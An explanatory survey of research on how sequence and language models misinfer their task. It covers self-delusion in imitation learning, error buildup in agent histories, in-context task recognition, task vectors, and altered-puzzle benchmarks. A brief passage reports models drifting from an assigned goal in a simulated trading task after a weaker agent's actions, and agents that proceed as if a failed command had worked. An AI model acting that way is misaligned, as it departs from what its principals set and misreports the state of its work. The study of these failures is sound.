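Feedback from the environment can sometimes overcome self-delusion, but not always. Suppose the model in the left-right example gets feedback after each move on whether the move suited the task, and the feedback is right 80 percent of the time. The true task is B, but the model is already nearly certain of A and goes left nine times in ten. At each step, its own moves add an average of 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, to the log odds of A, while the feedback subtracts an average of 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83. The model therefore becomes more certain of A even though most of the feedback favors B.

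The two effects balance when the feedback is right 90 percent of the time, which is also how often the expert makes the typical move for its task. With more reliable feedback, the model recovers. A more consistent expert raises this threshold, so better demonstrations can make the model harder to correct.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found sharp boundaries of this kind in simulations of a five-lever game. They varied how often the expert and the feedback were wrong and checked the learner after 2,000 steps. A learner that treated its own choices as the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but a slight change in either error rate could make it fail. When it failed, it picked a lever at random on the first step and repeated that choice indefinitely, which they call latching, so it was right in about one episode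 in five. As in the calculation above, this learner tolerated noisier feedback when the expert was less consistent. A learner that did not use its own choices as evidence matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Swamy and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a learner trained on its own runs can match the expert's average reward in the long run if its history eventually identifies the task and it can recover from early mistakes. For a learner trained only on recordings, their bound adds up the errors from the whole episode, and they show that in some problems this learner's early mistakes do keep lowering its reward.

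In a test with a simulated cheetah, the target speed was hidden and the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A policy trained on expert recordings did worse on average when it had access to the last five steps, even though this history should have helped it infer the target. The history caused no such drop under DAgger, which, like counterfactual teaching, asks an expert what to do in situations the learner has reached itself.

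*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers who have heard the weather forecast. The drivers slow down when they expect ice. A car without the forecast might take its own high speed as evidence that the road is clear. Whether it recovers from this mistake depends on how much the road reveals about the ice compared with how much the drivers' behavior does. The error is likely to be large if experts act predictably while the environment is noisy. It can also be large if the hidden fact always affects the expert but changes the environment only in places. For example, a driver who expects ice on one bridge may slow down well before reaching it, while the road up to the bridge gives the car no warning.

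Vuorio and colleagues tested three noisy control tasks: a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a cheetah with a hidden target speed, and an ant with a hidden goal. Ordinary imitation with a memory performed much worse than the same method given the hidden facts. DAgger quickly approached the informed version's performance in all three.

Their own method doesn't need an expert to query during training. It trains an inference network on data that the learner collects without knowing the hidden fact. Because the learner's actions give no extra clue to that fact, the network has to learn from how the environment responds. The network then estimates the hidden fact behind each expert recording, and the policy learns to imitate the expert given that estimate. The method matched DAgger in two of the three tasks and came close in the third. However, the learner must be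 able to practice in the environment, and the method assumes that the hidden fact stays fixed throughout an episode.

### Language models and their own words

A language model's input includes the words it has already written. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may treat its guess as fact and base later text on it.

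But developers also train current agents by reinforcement learning on their own actions. In that training, the model's guesses are followed by their actual consequences, so treating a guess as knowledge should lower the model's reward. Douglas and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion. They also trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the ten settings that never changed. It learned to predict that its guesses at the other five would work. Further training on its own games, with the failures marked, cut the divergence between predicted and actual outcomes from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the training had mainly reduced its overconfidence. They leave tests on full-scale language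 models to future work.

They also show that a model's actions can mislead it about who is acting. In an invented card game, playing three diamonds always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever is played next. Among random players, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, because few who start with a diamond go on to play two more. A model that learns from these players and then imitates the winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time. It treats an opening diamond as evidence that the player will soon make a mistake, even though the model would have played the next two diamonds.

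Something similar may happen when a language model's history contains errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numerical values and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers counted an update as correct if it followed properly from a wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a clean history but were still less accurate with a flawed one.

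This is a measured causal effect, since the researchers controlled the history. Its connection with self-delusion is an analogy, because the prompt stated the task and the models had no hidden task to infer. The models may still have continued the text as a careless author would.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. If that is why, the result is less reassuring about agents that must build on their previous work, because redoing a day of changes to a company's files is harder than recomputing a sum from the original numbers.

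An outside correction can quickly stop a model from continuing an error in its history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records with its reasoning mode off. Around the hundredth record, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before each new record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model may simply have been adding 1 to the last number it saw, which requires no belief about a task.

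*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested language models on gambling games with ten levers and found the closest match to latching. Gemma2 2B, a small model, favored an action more strongly the more often it appeared in the model's history, even when its reward was low. Again, the model could be copying without inferring anything about which lever is best.

Newer models resist some of these effects. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task, even under pressure to abandon it. But they often drifted when their history began with a weaker agent's actions, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often reached the right answer despite errors researchers had inserted into their reasoning.

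Chat formats could help, because they mark which words came from the model and which from the user. Ortega and colleagues argue that a sequence model should treat a word it chose and the same word from outside as different symbols. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a small reasoning model that was stuck rechecking its work. An instruction inserted into its own reasoning had no lasting effect, but the same instruction sent as a new user message led it to the right answer. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

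### Early errors in long agent tasks

Mistakes also cluster in records of agents at work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, 40.4 percent of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0 percent of steps after a correct one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 percent. After a first mistake, 69.5 percent of runs never recovered. These are correlations, and hard tasks would produce clusters of errors even if no error caused another.

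Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Success rates fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which varied by type of task. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a human's when checked on 40 failures. Planning errors were especially damaging because they often came early and affected later steps. Another category, "history error accumulation", covers agents that carry earlier mistakes forward.

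Two of the examples in that category probably have different causes. In one, a command fails without a visible error, and the agent continues as though it had worked. This resembles self-delusion, because the agent seems to treat issuing the command as evidence that the system has changed. In the other, an agent builds a database table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. The error is in the table, so it would spread even if the agent never treated its own actions as evidence. The failure labels don't separate these causes, and reinforcement learning on the agent's own actions would not necessarily fix both.

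Early guesses can also persist because nobody corrects them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models and found that performance fell by an average of 39 percent when users revealed their requirements gradually instead of all at once. The models often made early assumptions and relied on them too heavily. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that an early guess isn't simply an error, and that the simulated users in that test never corrected wrong assumptions. Rewriting the users' messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the lost performance. A user's silence may give a model no reason to drop its guess, but it doesn't justify growing more confident in it. These experiments measured the models' answers, so they can't show whether the models' confidence grew.

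## Language models that recognize a task from examples

A prompt can specify a task through examples alone. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts "Polish" as the most likely next word. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to give nationalities, and the model's weights don't change, so the model has to infer the task from the two examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

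In-context learning covers two abilities. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it learned in training. In task learning, it learns an input-output rule from the examples themselves. A model that can only recognize tasks is limited to those it learned in training, so more examples of a new task may increase its confidence in the wrong familiar task.

### Inference over tasks met in training

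The nationality prompt comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which treats in-context learning as task inference. It assumes that every training document has a hidden "concept". A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it does the same with a prompt:

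p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts in training, and the last factor is the model's belief about its task.

Prompts differ from the text such a model was trained on, because a biography of Einstein does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example contains enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the misleading effect of the jumps. They measure that evidence by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Longer examples provide more evidence, and both the inputs and the answers contribute to it.

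The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in training. Xie and colleagues used an artificial language to test what happens when it isn't. They generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model. In such a model, unseen states determine which words appear. Small transformers trained on these documents answered more accurately when prompts contained more or longer examples. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed.

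### Regression tasks with a known ideal answer

Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a given task is new to the model. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) avoids this problem by training small transformers on linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight numbers, and each example pairs a random input x with a target y = w · x plus noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts the next target. During training, w always comes from a fixed list of M tasks, and the researchers vary M.

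They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The first is the best possible if the task is on the training list. It estimates w as

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that training task i makes on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. This is an average of the training tasks, weighted by the exact Bayesian belief in each.

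The second predictor is ridge regression, which is the best possible if w can be any list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The formula fits a line to the examples while shrinking its coefficients slightly toward zero.

A made-up example with one number instead of eight shows how differently they treat a new task. Suppose the training list contains only the slopes −1 and 1, and the new task has a slope of 0.4. Every input is 1 or −1, and the targets happen to contain no noise.

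| Examples seen | Estimate from the training list | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The first predictor's error rises from 0.4 to 0.6 because the examples shift its probabilities from an even split between two wrong slopes to near-certainty in the closer one.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues behaved like the first predictor, performing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformers began to beat the first predictor on new tasks. From about 1,000 tasks up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, extra training on the same list moved the transformer toward the first predictor, while above the threshold it moved the transformer toward ridge regression. On tasks midway between two training tasks, a transformer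 trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression, and one trained on 32 did as badly as the first predictor.

This is surprising because the training objective favors the first predictor however long the list is, so a transformer that behaves like ridge regression has a slightly higher training loss than it could have. The transformers also outperformed a version of the first predictor that blurred the list by the best possible amount, so an inability to store so many tasks precisely doesn't seem to explain the result. The threshold rose with the size of the problem, to roughly 65,000 tasks when w had 32 numbers. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so extra capacity can make a model rely on its list up to a larger number of tasks.

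Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer for a broader prior, although Raventós and colleagues call the result "non-Bayesian". The transformer had generalized from a list of tasks to the whole family of linear tasks, which included every new task in the experiment.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function types and also tested them on functions outside those mixtures. One mixture combined linear functions that use all 20 inputs with linear functions that use only two. The model did about as well on each type as a model trained on that type alone, so having to work out which type it faced barely hurt its performance. The models trained on a single type did poorly on the other type.

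Another model learned straight lines and sine waves, and it predicted well when the examples came from either. When they came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated, but erratic and mostly unrelated to the examples if both parts mattered. Yadlowsky and colleagues found something like the confident choice of the nearest line or wave that Berk's theorem suggests, but only close to the training data. Further away, the network's behavior depends on how it happens to extrapolate, as with the task encoders in simulated robots.

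### Examples with random labels

A language model's training text contains far more kinds of task than these experiments did. Early evidence suggested that models mostly recognized tasks from examples instead of learning them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so "A wonderful film" might be labeled "negative". Across 12 combinations of model and prediction method, with models of up to 175 billion parameters, this usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points.

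Using only wrong labels often did little more harm. On multiple-choice tasks, examples with wrong labels gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 97 percent of the improvement that correct examples gave. On classification tasks, its performance dropped by nearly 10 percent.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the input sentences with random text from elsewhere, performance usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. A Stanford AI Lab post on both papers connects these results to Xie and colleagues' account, in which the inputs, the set of labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels can all help a model identify a task. If the first three already show that the task is sentiment analysis, the model can answer from what it knows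 and ignore the pairing.

One model in the comparison, MetaICL, was trained specifically to learn from examples across many tasks. It lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points with random labels, less than most of the others. Its training tasks may have been so easy to recognize that it never needed to use the pairing of inputs with labels, much as an encoder trained on expert recordings never needed to use the rewards.

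The behavior Min and colleagues found makes a model robust when a user has mislabeled a few reviews by mistake, but a user who really wants an unusual labeling would get the ordinary one.

### Separating recognition from learning

Testing a model with random labels removes one source of evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model could have used that evidence. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore measured the ability to recognize a task separately from the ability to learn one from the labels. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) on 16 classification datasets.

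In the "gold" condition, the examples have correct labels, so both abilities can help. In the "random" condition, each label is drawn at random from the usual ones, so a model can do well only by recognizing the task. In the "abstract" condition, numbers, letters or symbols replace the labels, and the prompt doesn't otherwise describe the task. For example, "positive" might become 1 and "negative" 0. The assignment changes for every test item because even "0" is slightly associated with negative sentiment. In this condition, a model can do well only by learning from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of input.

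| Condition | Ability it measures | With larger models | With more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Both | Improves | Improves in large models |
| Random | Task recognition | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| Abstract | Task learning | Improves steeply | Improves in large models, but hardly at all in small ones |

Even the smallest models could recognize tasks. With eight randomly labeled examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model about 5 points above it. Larger models did little better with random labels. In the abstract condition, small models generally did worse than with random labels, but the largest models did much better when given 32 examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their performance with correct ordinary labels. The largest LLaMA model improved but did not match its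 own performance with those labels.

Model size explains why Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. Most of their models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Pan and colleagues also found that small models performed only slightly better with gold labels than with random ones. The gap widened with size because only large models could use the correct pairings of inputs and labels.

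The abstract condition doesn't prove that a model learned a task from scratch. A model that learns to answer 1 for favorable reviews still relies on a concept of sentiment from training and has only learned new names for its two values. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Performance with abstract labels also depended on the task's difficulty, rising more slowly for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment.

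### Flipped labels

The clearest test uses examples for which recognizing a familiar task and learning from the given labels lead to different answers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the researchers reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model keeps its usual accuracy if it ignores the reversal and falls below 50 percent if it follows it.

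An ideal learner would follow the reversal quickly. Suppose that, before seeing any examples, it gives reversed labels a probability of 1 in 1,000 and expects 5 percent of labels to be mistakes whether or not the task is reversed. Each flipped example then favors the reversed task by 19 to 1, and three such examples raise the probability of reversal to about 87 percent. The prompts in the experiment contained 16 examples per class.

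Small models hardly changed their answers when the answers in the examples were reversed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the reversal, and its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, dropped only to about chance, which means it stopped giving the familiar answers but didn't adopt the reversed ones.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks with written instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 percent for the smallest, but worse at following reversed labels. Accuracy was measured against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones would score below chance. When every label was flipped, ordinary PaLM fell to as low as 31 percent, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Both were given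 the same evidence for the unusual task, but the instruction-tuned versions apparently relied more on the familiar meanings of the words.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports similar results from later tests on LLaMA and Falcon models. The models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even at the largest number of examples tested. Familiar tasks can therefore keep an advantage that more examples don't remove. The same bias toward familiar tasks may also cause models to misread altered puzzles.

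### Competition during training

Recognition and learning do not always improve together as a model trains. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested versions of several models saved at different points in training, using Pan and colleagues' random and abstract conditions. They counted the two abilities as competing in an interval between saved versions if one improved by more than a percentage point while the other declined by more than a point. In some models, this happened in over half of the intervals.

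Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.591). Neither finding is strong evidence that one ability suppresses the other. Two accuracies that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, and the correlation is based on a few models, two of which clearly depart from the trend.

The practical result is more convincing. The saved version best at recognition was usually not the one best at learning. The researchers combined the two, weighting each by its performance, and found that two small models could together beat a single model with more than twice their total parameters. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, competition between recognition and learning was generally weaker in the larger ones. This may be because a larger network has enough capacity for both.

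Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They examined attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Each possible output word corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, so a set of labels such as "positive" and "negative" defines a small region of that space. Some heads move the model's internal state into this region, restricting the answer to the right set of labels. Others select the answer by turning the state toward one label within the region.

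The heads for task recognition and the heads for task learning overlapped little. Yang and colleagues removed heads and altered inputs, and their results indicate that each group affects mainly its own ability. They also checked induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Researchers had long credited these heads with in-context learning in general. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked at about the top 20 percent for recognition but only the top 50 percent for learning.

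"Task recognition" here means identifying only the set of possible labels, which is narrower than its meaning in Xie and colleagues' theory. A model could identify the labels and still apply the wrong rule, so an answer of "positive" or "negative" is weak evidence that it has understood what the user wants those labels to mean.

### Reading and replacing the inferred task

For simple tasks, researchers have found that a single network has something close to a separate belief about its task, which they could correct to test whether the network has misidentified that task. Single networks had previously seemed to have no such belief.

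Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". At a middle layer of the network, they copied the internal state at the last arrow, a long list of numbers that they call a task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and put the copied vector in place of the state at the arrow. If the vector contains the task, the model should answer "Yellow". (Plum is a stand-in, which ensures that the vector can't depend on the word the model will have to answer.)

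Across 18 tasks, including translation and naming capitals, models with the inserted vector kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with real examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. Vectors from different examples of the same task were similar, and some could be decoded into words. A vector for French-to-English translation yielded "English", although that word was not in the prompt.

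In a further experiment, Hendel and colleagues used a prompt whose examples showed one task, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, and inserted a vector from a different task, such as capitalizing the letter.

| Task in the examples | Task in the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, without insertion | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalize | 92% | 77% |
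| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly did the inserted task, even though the prompt still contained correct examples of the other one. The researchers deliberately caused this misidentification. The network carries out a task competently, and only its internal record of which task it faces is wrong.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced a model's record of the task to a small number of attention heads. They ran the model on examples whose answers had been shuffled so that they showed no consistent task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correctly answered examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector for a task is the sum of the most influential heads' average outputs,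 and in GPT-J ten heads were enough to form it.

They tested the vectors on six tasks, counting only items that the model answered correctly with ten real examples. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. When the prompt contained shuffled examples, adding the vector raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 52.3 to 96.5 percent. The vectors could also override a task stated in plain English. GPT-J almost never produced an antonym after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", but it did so in 52.7 percent of cases when the antonym vector was added.

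*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method from examples to other kinds of prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the heads by measuring how far each head's output on a task departs from a general prediction, instead of testing them one by one. This selected mostly the same heads on different samples of prompts.

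Not every task has such a vector. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) confirms that inserting a vector works for recalling facts, but inserting one for a task that involved sorting items into two categories left the model near chance. This suggests that information about the rule was spread over several positions in the prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, it may be a poor summary of any rule that becomes clear only by comparing examples.

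*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simple measure for reading the inferred task without running such experiments. The measure takes the model's internal state at an example's label, converts it at each layer into a ranking of possible words, and finds the rank of a word that names the task. The score is 1 divided by the best rank at any layer. When "France" was labeled "Paris" and "Germany" was labeled "Berlin", the word "capital" ranked first at layer 17, for a score of 1. When the labels were "bar" and "foo", the score fell to 0.

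On datasets where models recognized the task, adding examples after the first helped little. On others, such as one that required sorting questions by type, the models failed to recognize the task even though the examples were labeled correctly. They copied the label of an example similar to the test item if the prompt contained one, and otherwise tended to repeat the first example's label. Such a model answers in the right format without having identified a task, and a user who saw only one answer couldn't distinguish it from a real attempt.

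Zhao and colleagues' measure requires someone to know the right task word beforehand. It can confirm that a model has recognized an expected task, but a low score doesn't show which task the model has inferred instead.

### Examples that fit two tasks

In all these experiments, the examples either determined the task or were deliberately uninformative. Users' examples often fall in between, like the sample dialogues that led Gopher to generate the question "What's 6?". *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test that uses such ambiguous examples. If "The duck is in the canyon" is labeled X, the reason could be that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor location. The test has six such features, grouped in pairs, and every sentence can be sorted by either feature in its pair.

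In one experiment, each prompt contained two examples that fitted either of two features, and the instruction either named the right feature or withheld it. Without the name, people and the better models scored around 50 percent, the best possible result unless they happened to favor the right feature. However, people scored 100 percent on a task about whether a sentence contained a negation, probably because "not" stands out to them. The models showed no such preference. With the feature named, people were almost perfect, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The largest original GPT-3 model, which had not been trained on human feedback, did poorly.

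Another experiment used more examples, up to 20, in place of instructions. If the two features vary independently, five examples fit both explanations only once in 16 cases, so an ideal learner would be nearly perfect from then on. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but every model remained well below the ideal, often failing to use evidence that was sufficient to rule out the wrong task.

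Tamkin and colleagues gave ordinary language models further training on a small set of prompts that began ambiguously and became clear as examples accumulated. The models then did much better on new ambiguous tasks. Training on unambiguous prompts did not have this effect. Clear tasks do not require a model to track two possible explanations, just as the clothing classifier's training did not require it to learn a second guess.

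AmbiBench accepts only X or Y as an answer, so a model can't get credit for asking the user, which is the most useful response to two ambiguous examples. The models tested also date from 2022 and earlier, so the scores, like those from the label experiments, shouldn't be read as estimates for the models of 2026.

### The dispute over the Bayesian account

Theorists still disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that it is, and that remaining uncertainty about the task limits performance on a prompt, however good the training was. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian model to large language models, treating examples in a prompt and vectors added to a network's internal state as two ways of changing the same belief. This account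 fits the experiments in which an inserted vector overrode the examples.

Small transformers also show internal evidence of task recognition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied networks trained to continue random sequences, where each task had its own probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next. With up to 128 training tasks, the vectors passed between two parts of the network formed a separate cluster for each task, as expected if the network were choosing from a list of known tasks.

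The main objection to the view that in-context learning is Bayesian concerns consistency. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's expected next prediction must equal its current one, a requirement called the martingale property. Suppose a model predicts that the next label will be "positive" with probability 0.6. If it would raise this to 0.7 after a positive label and lower it to 0.45 after a negative one, its expected next prediction is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, as required. If it would stay at 0.6 after a negative label, the average is 0.66, so its confidence would be expected to rise before it received any evidence. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments showing that language models violate this property, which led the researchers who ran them to conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*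 (2025) takes a middle position, and its title suggests that the Bayesian account holds on average but not for each particular prompt.

A model can mistake a new task for a familiar one without following Bayes' rule exactly. A strong pull toward familiar tasks is enough to explain the flipped-label results, and a model can copy the first label without any belief about the task. Whether models follow the rule matters more for how far a developer can trust their confidence. If a model's predictions shift for reasons unrelated to the evidence, a developer can't treat a probability of 95 percent after eight examples as the model's belief about the task. One quick check is to present the same examples in several orders. In Xie and colleagues' artificial language, rearranging four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. If reordering also changes a model's answer to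 a user's question, its reading of the task depends on something other than what the examples have in common.

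## Language models that answer the familiar version of a changed puzzle

A model can mistake the task even when the user describes it fully, if the description resembles a well-known problem. Suppose two cars start from cities 300 kilometers apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometers per hour. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. If they drive away from each other, they never meet. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, failed this altered version in both Chinese and English, even though the altered version requires no arithmetic.

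### Pairs of original and altered problems

In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues built a test called RoR-Bench from pairs like this one. They asked 17 people to collect simple puzzles, mostly from online brain teasers and children's reasoning problems, and to change a key condition in each. The altered problem had to look almost the same as the original but require a different method and have only one reasonable answer. Changing only the numbers didn't count, because models handle such changes well.

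The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On the text problems, the average score was 52 points lower for the altered versions. The table shows results for five of the models, with and without an added statement that the problem is correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning.

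| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with statement | Altered, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 86% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 21% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 81% | 27% | 79% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 72% | 35% |

Models did worst on 32 altered problems that have no solution, such as using an inaccurate balance to find the odd ball among several. No model identified more than 15 percent of these as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified only 3 percent. Puzzles in training data presumably almost always have a solution, so a model that has recognized a puzzle has good reason to treat it as solvable.

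### Overriding a stated condition

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined how models go from a correctly stated problem to solving the wrong one. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 164 altered problems. Of these, 84 are competition mathematics problems with an unusual added condition, and 80 are variations on ten classic puzzles, changed so that the answer is much simpler.

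One altered puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, in which a breeding pair and its descendants multiply month by month. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, rejected this reading as trivial. It treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

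Jang and colleagues sort such overrides into three patterns:

- In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a clear statement and may switch between them partway through.
- In *input distrust*, it assumes that the problem contains a typing or translation error. One prompt stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs), and the model took this for a typing error.
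- In *partial instruction attention*, it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Extended reasoning made little difference to scores on the altered problems in RoR-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27 percent without it and 25 percent with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21 and 24 percent. Extended reasoning raised both models' scores on the original problems.

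It often did harm in ReasoningTrap. The table gives results on the altered puzzles. A language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took account of the problem's conditions, and the last column counts only the answers that did.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Noted the conditions | Correct | Correct when conditions noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 84% | 68% | 74% |
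| Qwen3-32B | On | 96% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Off | 80% | 54% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | On | 97% | 51% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 94% | 66% | 69% |

Reasoning nearly halved Qwen3-32B's accuracy but had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so thinking longer doesn't always do harm. The puzzles may also exaggerate the harm, because their answers are so simple that a model has little to gain from more reasoning.

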